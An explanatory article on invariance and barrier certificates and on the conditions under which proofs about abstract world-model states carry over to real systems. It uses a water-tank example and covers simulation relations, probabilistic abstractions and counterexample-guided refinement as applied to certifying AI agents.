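# Soundness of abstract world-model states used to certify open-world AI agents

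## What an invariance certificate proves about an agent

An invariance certificate is a mathematical object that shows that a system, once inside a certain set of situations, can never leave it. If the set contains no dangerous situations, the system stays safe for as long as it runs. Control engineers developed such certificates for safety-critical systems like air traffic control and life support, and computer scientists use close relatives of them to verify programs. In the 2020s, a group of researchers proposed them for AI agents, which choose one action after another in pursuit of a task. The mathematics always concerns a model, so whether the conclusion also holds for the real machine depends on how the model's states correspond to states of the world.

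### A tank that cannot overflow

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A tank holds water to a level x between 0 and 10 metres. At each step, a controller reads the level and pumps in 3 metres of water if x is below 4, and nothing otherwise. An unpredictable amount, between 0 and 1 metre, leaks out during the step. A level above 8 metres counts as an overflow.

A concrete state is a full description of the real system at one moment, including what no sensor measures. For now, we treat the level as the full description of the tank. A step takes the system from one concrete state to the next. Because the leak varies, a state can have many successors. For example, a level of 5 metres can be followed by any level between 4 and 5 metres. The safe set contains the states that are not dangerous, which here are the levels up to 8 metres. An invariant is a set of states that the system never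 leaves once it is inside.

The levels up to 8 form an invariant. If the level is below 4, the pump adds 3 metres and the leak can only subtract, so the next level is less than 7. If the level is between 4 and 8, the pump stays off and the level does not rise. Either way the next level is 8 or less, and the same argument applies at every later step. A tank that starts at 8 or less therefore never overflows.

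The proof covered a single step, and induction extended the result to all later steps. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) defines an inductive invariant by two conditions: the property holds in every initial state, and whenever it holds in a state, it also holds in the successor. A property can hold throughout every run and still fail the second condition. For example, "the level is never exactly 9" is true of every run that starts at 8 or less, but a level of 9.5 also has the property, and a leak of half a metre leads from there to 9. The usual remedy is to strengthen the claim until it meets both conditions. "The level is never above 8" meets them and implies the weaker claim.

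An invariant set represents physical safety only if it excludes every failure state, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states. The tank levels from 0 to 10 also form an invariant set, but this set includes overflows, so it doesn't show that the tank is safe. A certificate is a checkable object that proves a set is invariant and excludes every failure state. For the tank, the certificate is the set of levels up to 8 together with the two-case argument, and anyone can check it without watching the tank.

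An invariance certificate suits an agent with no fixed end date because its one-step proof covers runs of any length. Testing can't cover an endless run, and a million safe miles support a claim about a self-driving car's failure rate only while the roads and the other drivers stay as they were. Computing forward from the starting states, one step at a time, gives a proof only up to some last step, and is generally intractable for complicated systems.

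The proof also doesn't require understanding how the agent works internally. Suppose a neural network decides how much to pump, and nobody understands how it decides. A filter between the network and the pump lets an amount u through if x + u is at most 8, and otherwise pumps nothing. Since the leak never adds water, the level stays at 8 or less whatever the network proposes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes safety filters as working independently of the control policy, checking each proposed action and modifying it where safety requires. The filter's reliability depends on how accurately it reads x and models the pump.

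### Certificates in the form of functions

For a system with many continuous quantities, such as a drone, it is often easier to search for a barrier function than to write down an invariant set directly. The sign of this function of the state marks a safe region, and its rate of change shows that the system cannot leave that region. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the method for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. In its simpler version, the function B is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every initial state, and never increases as the system moves. A run that starts with B at or below zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state. (Much of the later literature flips the sign, so that positive means safe.) For the tank, B(x) = x − 8 has the right signs, but it rises when the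 pump runs, such as from −6 at level 2 to −3 at level 5. B(x) = max(x, 7) − 8 never rises, because it stays at −1 during a step that starts below 4 metres, and from 4 metres upward the level does not rise.

Whether a certificate proves safety depends on the exact wording of its conditions. Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a version that restricts the rate of change only where B equals zero, which admits many more functions. Prajna's thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), gives a counterexample in which a point moves to the right at constant speed, starts at −1 or further left, and is in danger from +1 onward. The function x³ has the right signs, and its slope is zero at zero, the only place where the condition applies. The function therefore meets the conditions even though the point moves into danger. To rule out such cases, the thesis states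 a version that also requires a non-zero slope wherever B is zero.

Supermartingale certificates are the counterpart for systems with randomness, where safety often cannot be guaranteed with certainty. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Oumer and colleagues use a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, is at most some number γ at every initial state, and does not rise in expectation from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most γ. If each run is stopped when it first reaches an unsafe state, the average of B over all runs is still at most γ. B is at least 1 on the stopped runs and never negative on the others, so the stopped runs can make up at most a fraction γ of the total. The general result is Ville's inequality. As with the tank, someone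 has to check only one step.

Many noisy systems have no useful certificate of this kind. For example, suppose the tank has a faulty pump that adds 3 metres at each step with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of other steps and whatever the level. Five faults in a row overflow the tank from any starting level, and over an endless run this will eventually happen. The true probability of an overflow is therefore 1, and no certificate can prove a lower bound. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) recalls an older result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. (Strictly, the constant function 1 always qualifies, but it only shows that the probability is at most 1.) The paper instead lets the expected value of B rise a little and limits the guarantee to a finite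 time. In the simplest case, if the expected value rises by at most β per unit of time, the probability of danger within time T is at most the starting value of B plus βT. For the faulty pump, with time counted in steps, this gives a probability of at most 10% over 1,000 steps and no useful bound over 10,000. Because the guarantee can weaken this much over time, anyone reading a probabilistic certificate should check its time horizon first.

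A weak bound is not evidence that a system is dangerous. Oumer and colleagues computed certificates for a system that halves its state at each step and adds a little noise. The state starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step takes it to about 1.15 at most, so the noise would have to exceed nine standard deviations to put it in the unsafe range, and after that it only moves further away. Yet with a polynomial of degree three, the solver could guarantee only a 0.6% probability of safety. The guarantee rose to 10.8% with degree six and 38.9% with degree ten, because the solver was searching a larger family of functions for the same system.

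In principle, good certificates exist far more often than this suggests, though the theorems that show this don't make them easy to find. Prajna proved that, under some technical conditions, a continuous system without randomness is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) proves a related result for random systems with countably many states. For a broad class of properties over time, there are certificates whose bounds are arbitrarily close to the true probability.

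### From the real system to abstract states

The argument so far assumes that somebody can write down the state. That was already a simplification for the tank, whose concrete state includes the wear on the pump, the dirt on the level sensor and the person about to open a valve by hand. For an agent that runs errands on the internet or moves around a hospital, the concrete state includes other people's computers and intentions. This state is far too large to compute with, the agent observes only a small part of it, and no complete description of it exists.

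So the proof has to use a smaller set of abstract states. Each abstract state is a label in the model that stands for a set of concrete states, and the abstraction map assigns these labels to concrete states. Three labels are enough for the tank: "low" for levels below 4, "middle" for 4 to 8, and "high" for anything above 8. One step from low leads to a level between 2 and 7, and one step from middle leads to a level between 3 and 8, so the new label is low or middle in both cases. Low and middle together therefore form an invariant that excludes high, and we can prove safety by checking a table with a few entries instead of infinitely many levels. If the sensor is off by up to 10 centimetres, a true level of 3.95 may get the label low or middle, so it is safer for the map to be a relation that assigns both labels than a function that assigns only one.

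Suppose the tank has a hatch, and heavy rain can add a metre of water in one step, raising the level from 7.5 to 8.5. The table contains no step from middle to high, so the proof about the labels remains valid even though the tank overflows, and checking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from a target and at each step moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back. On level ground it slips a quarter of the time, so the distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average, and a certificate for arrival, not safety, proves that the robot reaches the target with probability one. The real ground has a slope between positions 3 and 7, which makes slipping more likely. In the steepest case the example allows, the robot always slips at position 5 and never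 gets past it, even though the certificate is still valid for level ground.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for using such proofs on AI, with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the tank example, the table of labels is the world model, "never high" is the specification, and whoever goes through the table is the verifier. The world model may leave out most of the world, since the right amount of detail depends on the specification and the use. But it should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate,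 meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated for anyone to build such a model. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the guarantee can account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a reasonable answer for short tasks, but the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. With ε at one in a million, an agent that acts once a minute has a guarantee of only about 37% after a million steps, which takes just under two years. The proof covers an endless run in the model, but the guarantee about the real world falls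 toward zero unless somebody can show that the model leaves nothing out.

That part of the work is also the least advanced. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says they remain challenging to construct. Learning the model does not remove the difficulty. In *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian construct a system whose compressed representation always looks safe, with no detectable model error, while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Meanwhile, proofs are getting easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British government-funded programme for AI-assisted verification, Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For an agent in the open world,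 the most important assumption is the link between labels and reality, which raises the question of when a proof about abstract states holds for the real system.

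## The conditions an abstract state space must meet

A proof about abstract states holds for the real system if the model meets four conditions. The concrete system has states, steps between them, a set of possible starting states and a set of dangerous states. The model has labels, a table of steps between labels, a set of starting labels and a set of labels that count as safe. The abstraction is sound if all of the following hold:

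- Coverage: every concrete state that the system can reach has at least one label.
- Start: every possible starting state has a label that is one of the model's starting labels.
- Steps: whenever the system can go from state x to state y in one step, the table has a step from every label of x to every label of y.
- Danger: no label that counts as safe stands for a set with a dangerous concrete state in it.

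An abstract invariant is a set I of labels that contains all the starting labels, that no step in the table leaves, and in which every label counts as safe. If such a set exists, the concrete state has a label in I at every moment of every real run. The start condition makes this true at the beginning. If it is true at some state x, which has a label a in I, and the system steps to y, then y has some label b because of coverage. The table has a step from a to b because of the step condition, and no step leaves I, so b is also in I. By induction, the claim holds throughout the run, and because of the danger condition the run never reaches a dangerous state. The reachable concrete states with a label in I therefore form a concrete invariant that excludes danger.

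The argument makes no other assumptions about the real system. It holds for any number of dimensions and any kind of agent, because the concrete system includes the agent's decisions and the steps include everything the agent might choose to do.

### A small failure for each condition

Coverage is easy to overlook because the step condition only requires table entries between labels. Suppose a builder labels only the levels up to 8 metres, believing the water never rises higher, but a lorry sometimes adds two metres of water to the tank. A step from 7.5 to 9.5 metres ends at a level without a label, so it adds nothing to the table. The table for low and middle therefore looks complete even though the tank overflows.

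*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists four errors typical of inexperienced builders, starting with gaps in coverage. The others are missing steps, deleting inconvenient behaviour without proving the deletion harmless, and translating the safety requirement wrongly. The paper's own running example contains a coverage gap. A small vehicle drives around an area 50 units long and 40 wide, divided into ten strips in each direction. The printed version swaps the cutting points for the two directions, so the strips along the 50-unit side stop at 40. A vehicle at 45 on that side has no label, although the goal region extends to 48.

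An abstract state space can cover every situation its other labels miss by adding a catch-all label that counts as dangerous. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) similarly treat the whole unsafe region as one abstract state that the system never leaves, and prove that their method gives the same results as it would with a finer division of that region. Even with a catch-all label, somebody still has to notice the steps that lead into it.

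The start condition fails if a maintenance crew fills the tank to 9 metres and the model starts in the state "low". The set of levels up to 8 metres is still an invariant, but the tank did not start in it. For an agent, the start condition must hold again at every restart. A robot that reboots halfway up a ramp while carrying a load begins in a state that a model starting at the charging station may not include.

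The rain through the open hatch, which raised the tank's level from 7.5 to 8.5 metres, broke the step condition. A builder can also break it by simulating only the midpoint of each label to fill in the table. Suppose a stronger pump adds 5 metres per step. From 2 metres, the midpoint of "low", the next level is 6 to 7 metres. From 6 metres, the midpoint of "middle", it is 5 to 6. The table then has no path to "high", but a tank at 3.9 metres, which is still "low", can go to 8.9, which is "high".

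Sampling many points instead of one narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Peper and colleagues built one of their vehicle models, with 216,000 cells, from about 19 million randomly drawn states. They could then guarantee, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of uniformly drawn states take a step missing from the table. They also express this as a guarantee that the table contains every step whose probability is at least 1%. But a uniform draw has only a 1 in 216,000 chance of landing in any given cell, so no step has a probability near 1% and the second guarantee covers no steps. The first guarantee is still meaningful, but a vehicle under control doesn't visit states uniformly and may take the missing steps more often.

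The danger condition fails when a builder judges a label by one typical state. If a gauge rounds to whole metres, the label "8" covers levels from 7.5 to 8.5. When 8 metres is safe but 8.3 is not, a builder who checks only 8 metres will mark the label safe, and a tank that starts at 8.3 metres will be in danger despite its valid certificate. Peper and colleagues avoid this by translating requirements strictly. They treat a label as having a required property only if every concrete state it covers has that property, and as free of a forbidden property only if none of those states has it.

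### Safe sets for learned labels

With a learned encoder, nobody chooses the sets behind the labels. The encoder E compresses a concrete state into a short vector, the latent state, and the concrete states that share a latent state may have little in common. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, therefore work backwards from danger. They map every unsafe concrete state through the encoder and count as safe only the latent states that remain. If S is the safe set and a superscript c means "everything outside", the induced safe set is (E(Sᶜ))ᶜ. A latent state belongs to it exactly when no unsafe concrete state maps there. (A latent vector to which nothing maps at all also belongs to it, which does no harm if E is defined on every state the system can reach.)

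For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and a state is unsafe if the car can no longer stop in time. The car's top speed is 30 metres per second and the brakes slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 60 metres to stop from top speed. If the encoder keeps the distance but drops the speed, every distance below 60 metres corresponds to at least one unsafe state, so the induced safe set contains only distances of 60 metres or more. A car moving at 3 metres per second needs only 60 centimetres to stop, but it counts as unsafe at 10 metres from the wall because the encoder dropped its speed. The opposite rule, under which a latent state is safe if some safe state maps to it, would count 10 metres as safe even for a car at top speed.

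An extreme case shows why the rule matters so much. Lutkus and colleagues mention the trivial encoder that sends every state to the same point. A latent model predicts the next latent state perfectly in this case, since there is only one, so a training objective that measured only this prediction error would be fully satisfied. The induced safe set is empty as soon as one unsafe state exists, and nobody can certify anything. Under the opposite rule, everything would be certified. So a small prediction error in the latent space is no evidence for the danger condition. (When the error is not exactly zero, the certificate also needs a margin.)

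### Simulation relations and abstract interpretation

Computer scientists worked out most of these conditions long before anyone wanted to certify AI agents. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, defined when one program simulates another. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the idea to a handwritten memo of 1970. Milner had noticed that programmers store data in whatever form suits the machine but think about it in more natural terms. In one of the memo's examples, a program replaces every "o" in "foo" with "bar" to get "fbarbar". The program manipulates arrays, though the programmer thinks of them as strings. Milner made explicit the correspondence between the real program and the ideal one the programmer has in mind, and showed that if the ideal program is correct, so is the real one.

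To prove a simulation, a builder lists the pairs of corresponding states and checks each pair for one step, as in an invariance proof. Milner noted that simulation is a quasi-ordering, so simulations can be chained. A builder can go from equations of motion to a fine grid, then from the grid to a few labels, and check each stage separately.

The step condition at the start of this section is stricter than necessary when states have several labels. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, put the main variants of this condition into one framework. In a forward simulation, each label of the current state needs a step to at least one label of the next state, not to all of them. A real step may also correspond to several model steps, or to none if nothing visible happens. This helps with agents because one model step, such as "fetch the parcel", can span thousands of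 motor commands. The label then stays the same during most of those commands, and it has to cover everything that can happen during that time, including the dangers.

Dalrymple and colleagues define sound abstraction in a footnote, for world models that have been formally verified against the laws of physics. Under their definition, any result of letting the real system take a step and then looking up the label must also be a possible result of looking up the label first and then letting the model take a step. If each state has exactly one label, this is the step condition. The definition places no requirements on starting states or danger, and on its own it doesn't ensure coverage either. If the real system steps to a state without a label, the lookup gives no result, and an empty set of results is contained in any other set. The tank with the lorry therefore meets the definition, unless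 one also requires every state to have a label.

With several labels per state, the footnote's version, which the paper also calls "reverse simulation", corresponds to what Lynch and Vaandrager call a backward simulation. Suppose a model has a delivery van choose between the north and south bridges at the depot, but the real driver decides at the fork. Until then the van has both labels, "heading north" and "heading south". When it takes the south bridge, the model has no matching step from "heading north", so there is no forward simulation. The backward version requires only that each new label have a step from some old one, and here there is a step from "heading south". Safety proofs still carry over to the real system, but now all labels of a starting state have to be starting labels, because a state with one label in the invariant may have a successor with none. If all the labels of a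 state are in the invariant, so are all the labels of its successors.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs, expresses the same requirement in terms of sets. An analyser for the tank could track only the interval of possible levels. If it starts with 0 to 8, the interval after one step is 2 to 8. This lies inside 0 to 8, so 0 to 8 is an invariant. The analyser may round 2 to 8 outwards to 1 to 9 and remain sound, though it can then no longer prove the invariant, but it must never round inwards. Similarly, every approximation in building an abstract model, from floating-point arithmetic to guesses about friction, may add possible behaviour but must not remove any.

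All these theories compare two systems that are both defined mathematically, so a computer can in principle check each condition. For an agent in a hospital corridor, only the model is defined this way, so part of the evidence for the conditions has to come from measurement.

### Soundness and precision

A model whose only label is "anything" is sound if every state has that label, the label is a starting label, and the table has one step, from the label to itself. But the label contains dangerous states, so it can't count as safe, and the model proves nothing. Soundness only rules out false proofs of safety. Whether a sound model can prove anything safe depends on its precision, meaning how few impossible behaviours it adds.

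The guarantee also runs in one direction only. If the model is safe then the system is safe, but a path to danger in the model may be a spurious counterexample, which the real system can't follow. (Peper and colleagues twice print an "if and only if" here, which is a slip, since their text explains that a safe system can fail in the model.)

A sound model loses much more precision on some systems than on others. Peper and colleagues built tables by drawing a box around all the states that a cell can lead to and adding a step to every cell that the box touches. For a simple two-dimensional linear system with 10,000 cells, they verified 93% of the cells from which the requirement holds according to a separate fine-grained computation. For the vehicle, which has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, they verified only 22%, even with 216,000 cells. The vehicle's motion bends and shears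 the cells, so a box around the result also touches cells that the vehicle never enters from the starting cell. Using a tighter shape than a box hardly helped. The table built from samples did best, with 27%, because it contains only observed steps, but unlike the others it may be missing real steps.

The share of verified states does not measure a model's soundness, because it rises whether a builder removes impossible steps or leaves out real ones. Judging models by how much can be proved about them therefore tends to favor unsound ones. The legitimate way to gain precision is to refine the model, usually by splitting labels.

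### Models with probabilities

When steps are random, a table of possible steps is often too crude, because almost anything is possible with some small probability. The model then needs probabilities, but these differ among the concrete states that share a label, so each label and action is given a set of probability distributions. An interval MDP, for instance, defines this set by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each step. Gracia and Lahijanian call such a model sound if, for every safe concrete state and every action, the true distribution over the next labels is in the set for that state's label and that action. They also require that a run can never leave an unsafe label, so that any run that reaches one counts as a failure.

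Supermartingale certificates carry over from such a model by a short argument. Let each concrete state have exactly one label, and let B be a supermartingale certificate over the labels, with γ as its upper limit on the starting labels. Its expected value must not rise under any distribution that the model allows, so for every label a that is not dangerous and every distribution p in its set:

Σ p(b) · B(b) ≤ B(a), where the sum runs over all next labels b.

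Each concrete state is now given the value of its label. From a concrete state with label a, the expected next value is the same sum with the true distribution in place of p. The true distribution is in the set, so the sum is at most B(a). This function is therefore a supermartingale certificate for the real system, and the real probability of ever reaching danger is at most γ. If the expected value may rise by up to β per step, the same reasoning shows that the weaker bound γ + βT for T steps also holds for the real system. Gracia and Lahijanian prove the corresponding result for a broad class of requirements over a finite number of steps, where the model gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success.

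Those bounds can be sound and still too far apart to use. Gracia and Lahijanian give the example of a self-driving car that nobody could deploy because its probability of safety is known only to lie between 0.90 and 1. They point out that finer labels can drive the bounds further apart, and they show that one common way of constructing interval MDPs does not guarantee that the bounds converge to the true probability. The bounds do converge in a richer model that records the probability of landing in each cluster of labels instead of separate limits for each label. This result depends on several assumptions, including that the equations of the system are fully known.

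The set of distributions for an abstract state must contain the true distribution for each concrete state it covers, not just their average. Suppose a robot falls with a probability of 0.1% per step on a dry floor and 2% on a wet one, the floor is wet on 5% of days, and the label "corridor" covers both cases. Fitting a single probability to the records gives about 0.2% per step, or 18% over a hundred steps, but on a wet day the true figure is 87%. A sound model has to include the whole range from 0.1% to 2%, so its worst case is also 87%. This guarantee is weak, but it holds every day, even if the floor dries and gets wet again during the run, because the supermartingale argument requires only that the set contain the true distribution at each step, whatever has happened before.

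### When the next step depends on the past

A concrete state includes everything that affects what happens next, so earlier states add no information about the future. An abstract label omits some of these details, such as whether the floor is wet, so the next label can depend on how the system reached the current one.

Suppose the pump, once started, can't stop for two steps. At 3 metres per step, a tank at 3.9 metres can rise to 6.9 and then to 9.9. A builder who treats the level as the full state would still write that the water never rises from middle, and would certify a tank that overflows. With a smaller pump that adds 2 metres per step, the tank is safe. The pump starts only below 4 metres, so the level is below 6 after one step and below 8 after two. But a builder can't prove this using labels that mention only the level. Those labels allow a level of 7.9 metres with the pump still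 running, so a builder who covers every state in the label has to add a step from middle to high.

The repair is a history variable, an extra variable that records something about the past without changing how the system behaves. Here it records whether the pump has one more step to run. The labels are now "low and idle", "middle and idle", "halfway" (levels below 6 with one more pump step to come), and a catch-all label that counts as dangerous. From "low and idle", the tank goes to "halfway". From "halfway" or "middle and idle", it goes to "low and idle" or "middle and idle". None of these steps leads to the catch-all label, so the tank is safe. The variable can exist only in the proof, unless the agent's decisions depend on the label, in which case the machine has to store it.

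A refinement mapping is an abstraction map that is a function and preserves steps. Abadi and Lamport (1991), in *The existence of refinement mappings*, proved that if a detailed system implements an abstract one, adding auxiliary variables to the detailed system always makes such a mapping possible, under three technical assumptions. Merz (2017), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables*, gives a small example of why the variables are needed. One system stores all the numbers it has received, and another stores only the largest. They behave identically from outside, but no function can recover all the numbers from the largest one. Giving the second system a history variable that stores the full list solves the problem.

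History variables are not always enough. According to a note on the background of *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Jim Saxe found a simple example they could not handle, which led to prophecy variables, whose values predict future states. History variables also fail for the van whose model chooses its bridge at the depot, because its label depends on a decision the driver has not yet made. Lynch and Vaandrager showed that simulation relations achieve the same thing as these variables. A forward simulation amounts to adding history variables and then using a function, and a backward simulation amounts to doing the same with prophecy variables. A builder who allows several labels per state may therefore not need the extra variables.

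The theorem does not specify what to record. One bit is enough for the pump, but when an agent deals with people, what happens next may depend on a promise made last week. Recording the whole history would require too many states. A model with 20 labels that keeps only the last five labels already has up to 3.2 million combinations.

### The tank with an inexact sensor

The original tank certificate also depended on a hidden quantity, the error of the level sensor. Suppose the reading can differ from the true level by up to e metres. The controller pumps when the reading is below 4, so the pump may run at any true level below 4 + e. The next level can then come close to 7 + e.

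The second case of the original proof, that the pump stays off from 4 metres upwards, is wrong for any e above zero. The certificate is still true up to e = 1, because the table contains every real step. With an error of half a metre, for example, the pump may run at 4.4 metres and lift the water to 7.4, which is still middle, and the table already has a step from middle to middle. Above e = 1, the certificate is false. With an error of 1.5 metres, a tank at 5.4 metres can show 3.9, and the pump lifts the water to 8.4. The table lacks this step from middle to high, so the certificate is false even though, as with the open hatch, the proof over the table contains no mistake.

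It is better to define the labels by the true level than by the sensor reading, even though the controller has only the reading. Labels defined by the reading break the danger condition. With an error of 10 centimetres, a reading of 7.95 can mean a true level of 8.05, so the label for readings between 4 and 8 contains overflows and can't count as safe. If the labels refer to the true level, the sensor can be treated as part of the concrete system, with its error as one more source of uncertain steps. The builder can then see how much sensor error the design tolerates. If the error is at most e, a controller that pumps only when the reading is below 5 − e never pumps at a true level of 5 or more, so the next level stays below 8. For an error of up to 2 metres, that means switching at a reading of 3.

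The value of e comes from a data sheet or a calibration, not from the proof, and it can change. If dirt on the float shifts the reading down by a centimetre a week, a sensor that starts out perfectly calibrated will be off by more than 1 metre in just under two years, and from then on the original certificate is false. The simulated car in one of Peper and colleagues' case studies avoids this problem because its controller gets the true position from the simulator. A physical car would have to estimate its position, and the step condition would have to hold for every estimate its sensors could produce.

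## Building abstract states and refining them when the proof fails

Engineers have a standard procedure for refining an abstraction that is sound but too coarse to prove safety. They apply it to hybrid systems, which combine discrete modes with continuous motion. The tank is a small hybrid system because the pump is either on or off and the water level changes differently in each mode.

The procedure is a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A program called a model checker searches the table of labels for a path from a starting label to a dangerous one. If there is none, the proof is complete. If there is one, the program replays it on the concrete model, the equations and rules that describe the system in full detail. If the path also works there, the design has a fault. Otherwise the path is a spurious counterexample, and the program changes the abstraction to remove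 it and searches again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) developed the loop for systems with finitely many states, such as computer chips, building on earlier work by Kurshan. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) extended it to hybrid systems.

### Choosing the first labels

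Predicate abstraction is one way to choose labels. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the concrete state, and each label stands for one combination of answers. For the tank, the questions "is the level below 4?" and "is the level above 8?" have four combinations of answers. Yes to both is impossible, and the other three combinations are the labels low, middle and high.

Alur, Dang and Ivančić applied this method to hybrid systems in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (2002). The user supplies the predicates, and the tool explores the table without first building all of it. They tried it on a controller for coordinating vehicles and on a protocol that uses timing to keep two processes from using the same resource at once. The method succeeds only with suitable predicates, so they turned to finding predicates automatically in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate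 Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*.

The other common choice is a grid, which divides the range of each quantity into intervals, so the labels are boxes, or cells. A grid takes no insight to build, but its boundaries may not fall where the system's behaviour changes.

The tool then fills in the table by over-approximating the successors of each cell, often with a polyhedron (a shape with flat faces).

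### The tank with badly placed cells

Suppose a builder divides the tank's levels at 2, 6 and 8 metres without looking at the controller. In the table below, a square bracket includes the endpoint and a round one excludes it. The cell [2, 6) contains the pump's threshold of 4 metres. A simple tool doesn't distinguish between levels within a cell, so it allows the pump to be on or off at every level in this one.

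| Cell | Pump in the model | Levels after one step | Next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2) | on | [2, 5) | [2, 6) |
| [2, 6) | on or off | [1, 9) | all four |
| [6, 8] | off | [5, 8] | [2, 6) and [6, 8] |
| (8, 10] | off | (7, 10] | [6, 8] and (8, 10] |

The table has a step from [2, 6) to (8, 10], which is an overflow. In the concrete model, the pump adds 3 metres, so the water can end above 8 only if the pump runs at a level above 5. The controller runs it only below 4, so the overflow is spurious. From [2, 6), the water can reach only levels in [3, 7).

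Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues repair the abstraction in two ways. If the concrete model can't get from one cell to the next, they delete the step between them. If it can reach only part of the next cell, they split that cell into the reachable part and the rest. For the tank, deleting the false step would be enough to complete the proof. Splitting [2, 6) at the threshold also removes the cause of the false step, because the pump is then on throughout one part and off throughout the other.

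| Cell | Pump in the model | Levels after one step | Next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2) | on | [2, 5) | [2, 4) and [4, 6) |
| [2, 4) | on | [4, 7) | [4, 6) and [6, 8] |
| [4, 6) | off | [3, 6) | [2, 4) and [4, 6) |
| [6, 8] | off | [5, 8] | [4, 6) and [6, 8] |
| (8, 10] | off | (7, 10] | [6, 8] and (8, 10] |

The only cell that now leads to (8, 10] is (8, 10] itself. The four cells up to 8 metres therefore form an abstract invariant, so a tank that starts in any of them never overflows.

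### Where to split, and whether the loop ends

On longer paths, it is less obvious which cell to split. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give an example with twelve concrete states in four cells of three, where the model checker reports a path through all four cells. In the replay, runs reach only state 9 in the third cell, and state 9 has no step to the fourth. The step to the fourth cell starts from state 7, which no run reaches. The abstract model allows the path because the third cell contains both states, so the repair must give them different labels.

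State 8 is neither reachable nor a way into the fourth group, so it can go on either side. Large systems have many such leftover states, and where they go affects how many labels the refined model needs. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest refinement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. Their program puts all the leftover states on the same side as state 7, which is fast but may create more labels than necessary.

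The loop always ends if there are finitely many concrete states, because a label that covers only one state can't be split further. With infinitely many states, it may keep splitting labels forever, though it can still end quickly if the labels track the right quantity. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. Starting from the string MI, a player may add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The goal is to determine whether the player can ever produce MU.

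Although there are infinitely many strings, three labels are enough to decide whether the player can turn MI into MU. Each string's label is the remainder when its number of I's is divided by 3. Only doubling changes this remainder, and it turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1. MI has remainder 1 and MU has remainder 0, so the player can never produce MU. Labels based only on length could not prove this, no matter how many there were, because MI and MU are equally long.

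The replay has to compute successors too, and for hybrid systems it usually over-approximates them. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues prove that a verdict of "safe" is still correct in this case. But the replay may fail to expose a spurious path, so a reported fault may not be real. Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, address this problem by tracking a second set, which contains only states that the system can definitely reach, so any danger found in that set is real.

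If a system is required to eventually do something, a false alarm can be a loop in the model. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose model merges green and yellow into "go". The model can stay in "go" forever, though the real light always returns to red. Grids often contain such loops because many cells are wider than the distance the system covers in one step.

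In their practical guide, Peper and colleagues let a builder remove a cell's self-loop (its step to itself) only with a deterministic or probabilistic certificate that this is sound. In the tank, for example, the cell [6, 8] has a self-loop. If the leak can be zero, the water level may stay in that cell forever, so the self-loop must remain. If at least 10 centimetres leak out per step, the level leaves the cell within 21 steps and the builder can remove the self-loop.

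### What the replay cannot find

The largest system that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues tested was a multimedia processor designed by Fujitsu. Two leading model checkers failed on it, but the new program abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed. On a smaller benchmark, a model of the PCI bus, it checked ten requirements in less than a quarter of the time the same model checker needed with a simpler reduction. The gain was small on the three easiest benchmarks.

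Fujitsu's engineers had already cut the processor's full description by hand from about 61,500 lines to about 10,600, and the program used a translation of this shorter version. Replaying a path could therefore show whether it was possible in the engineers' model, but not whether that model matched the chip.

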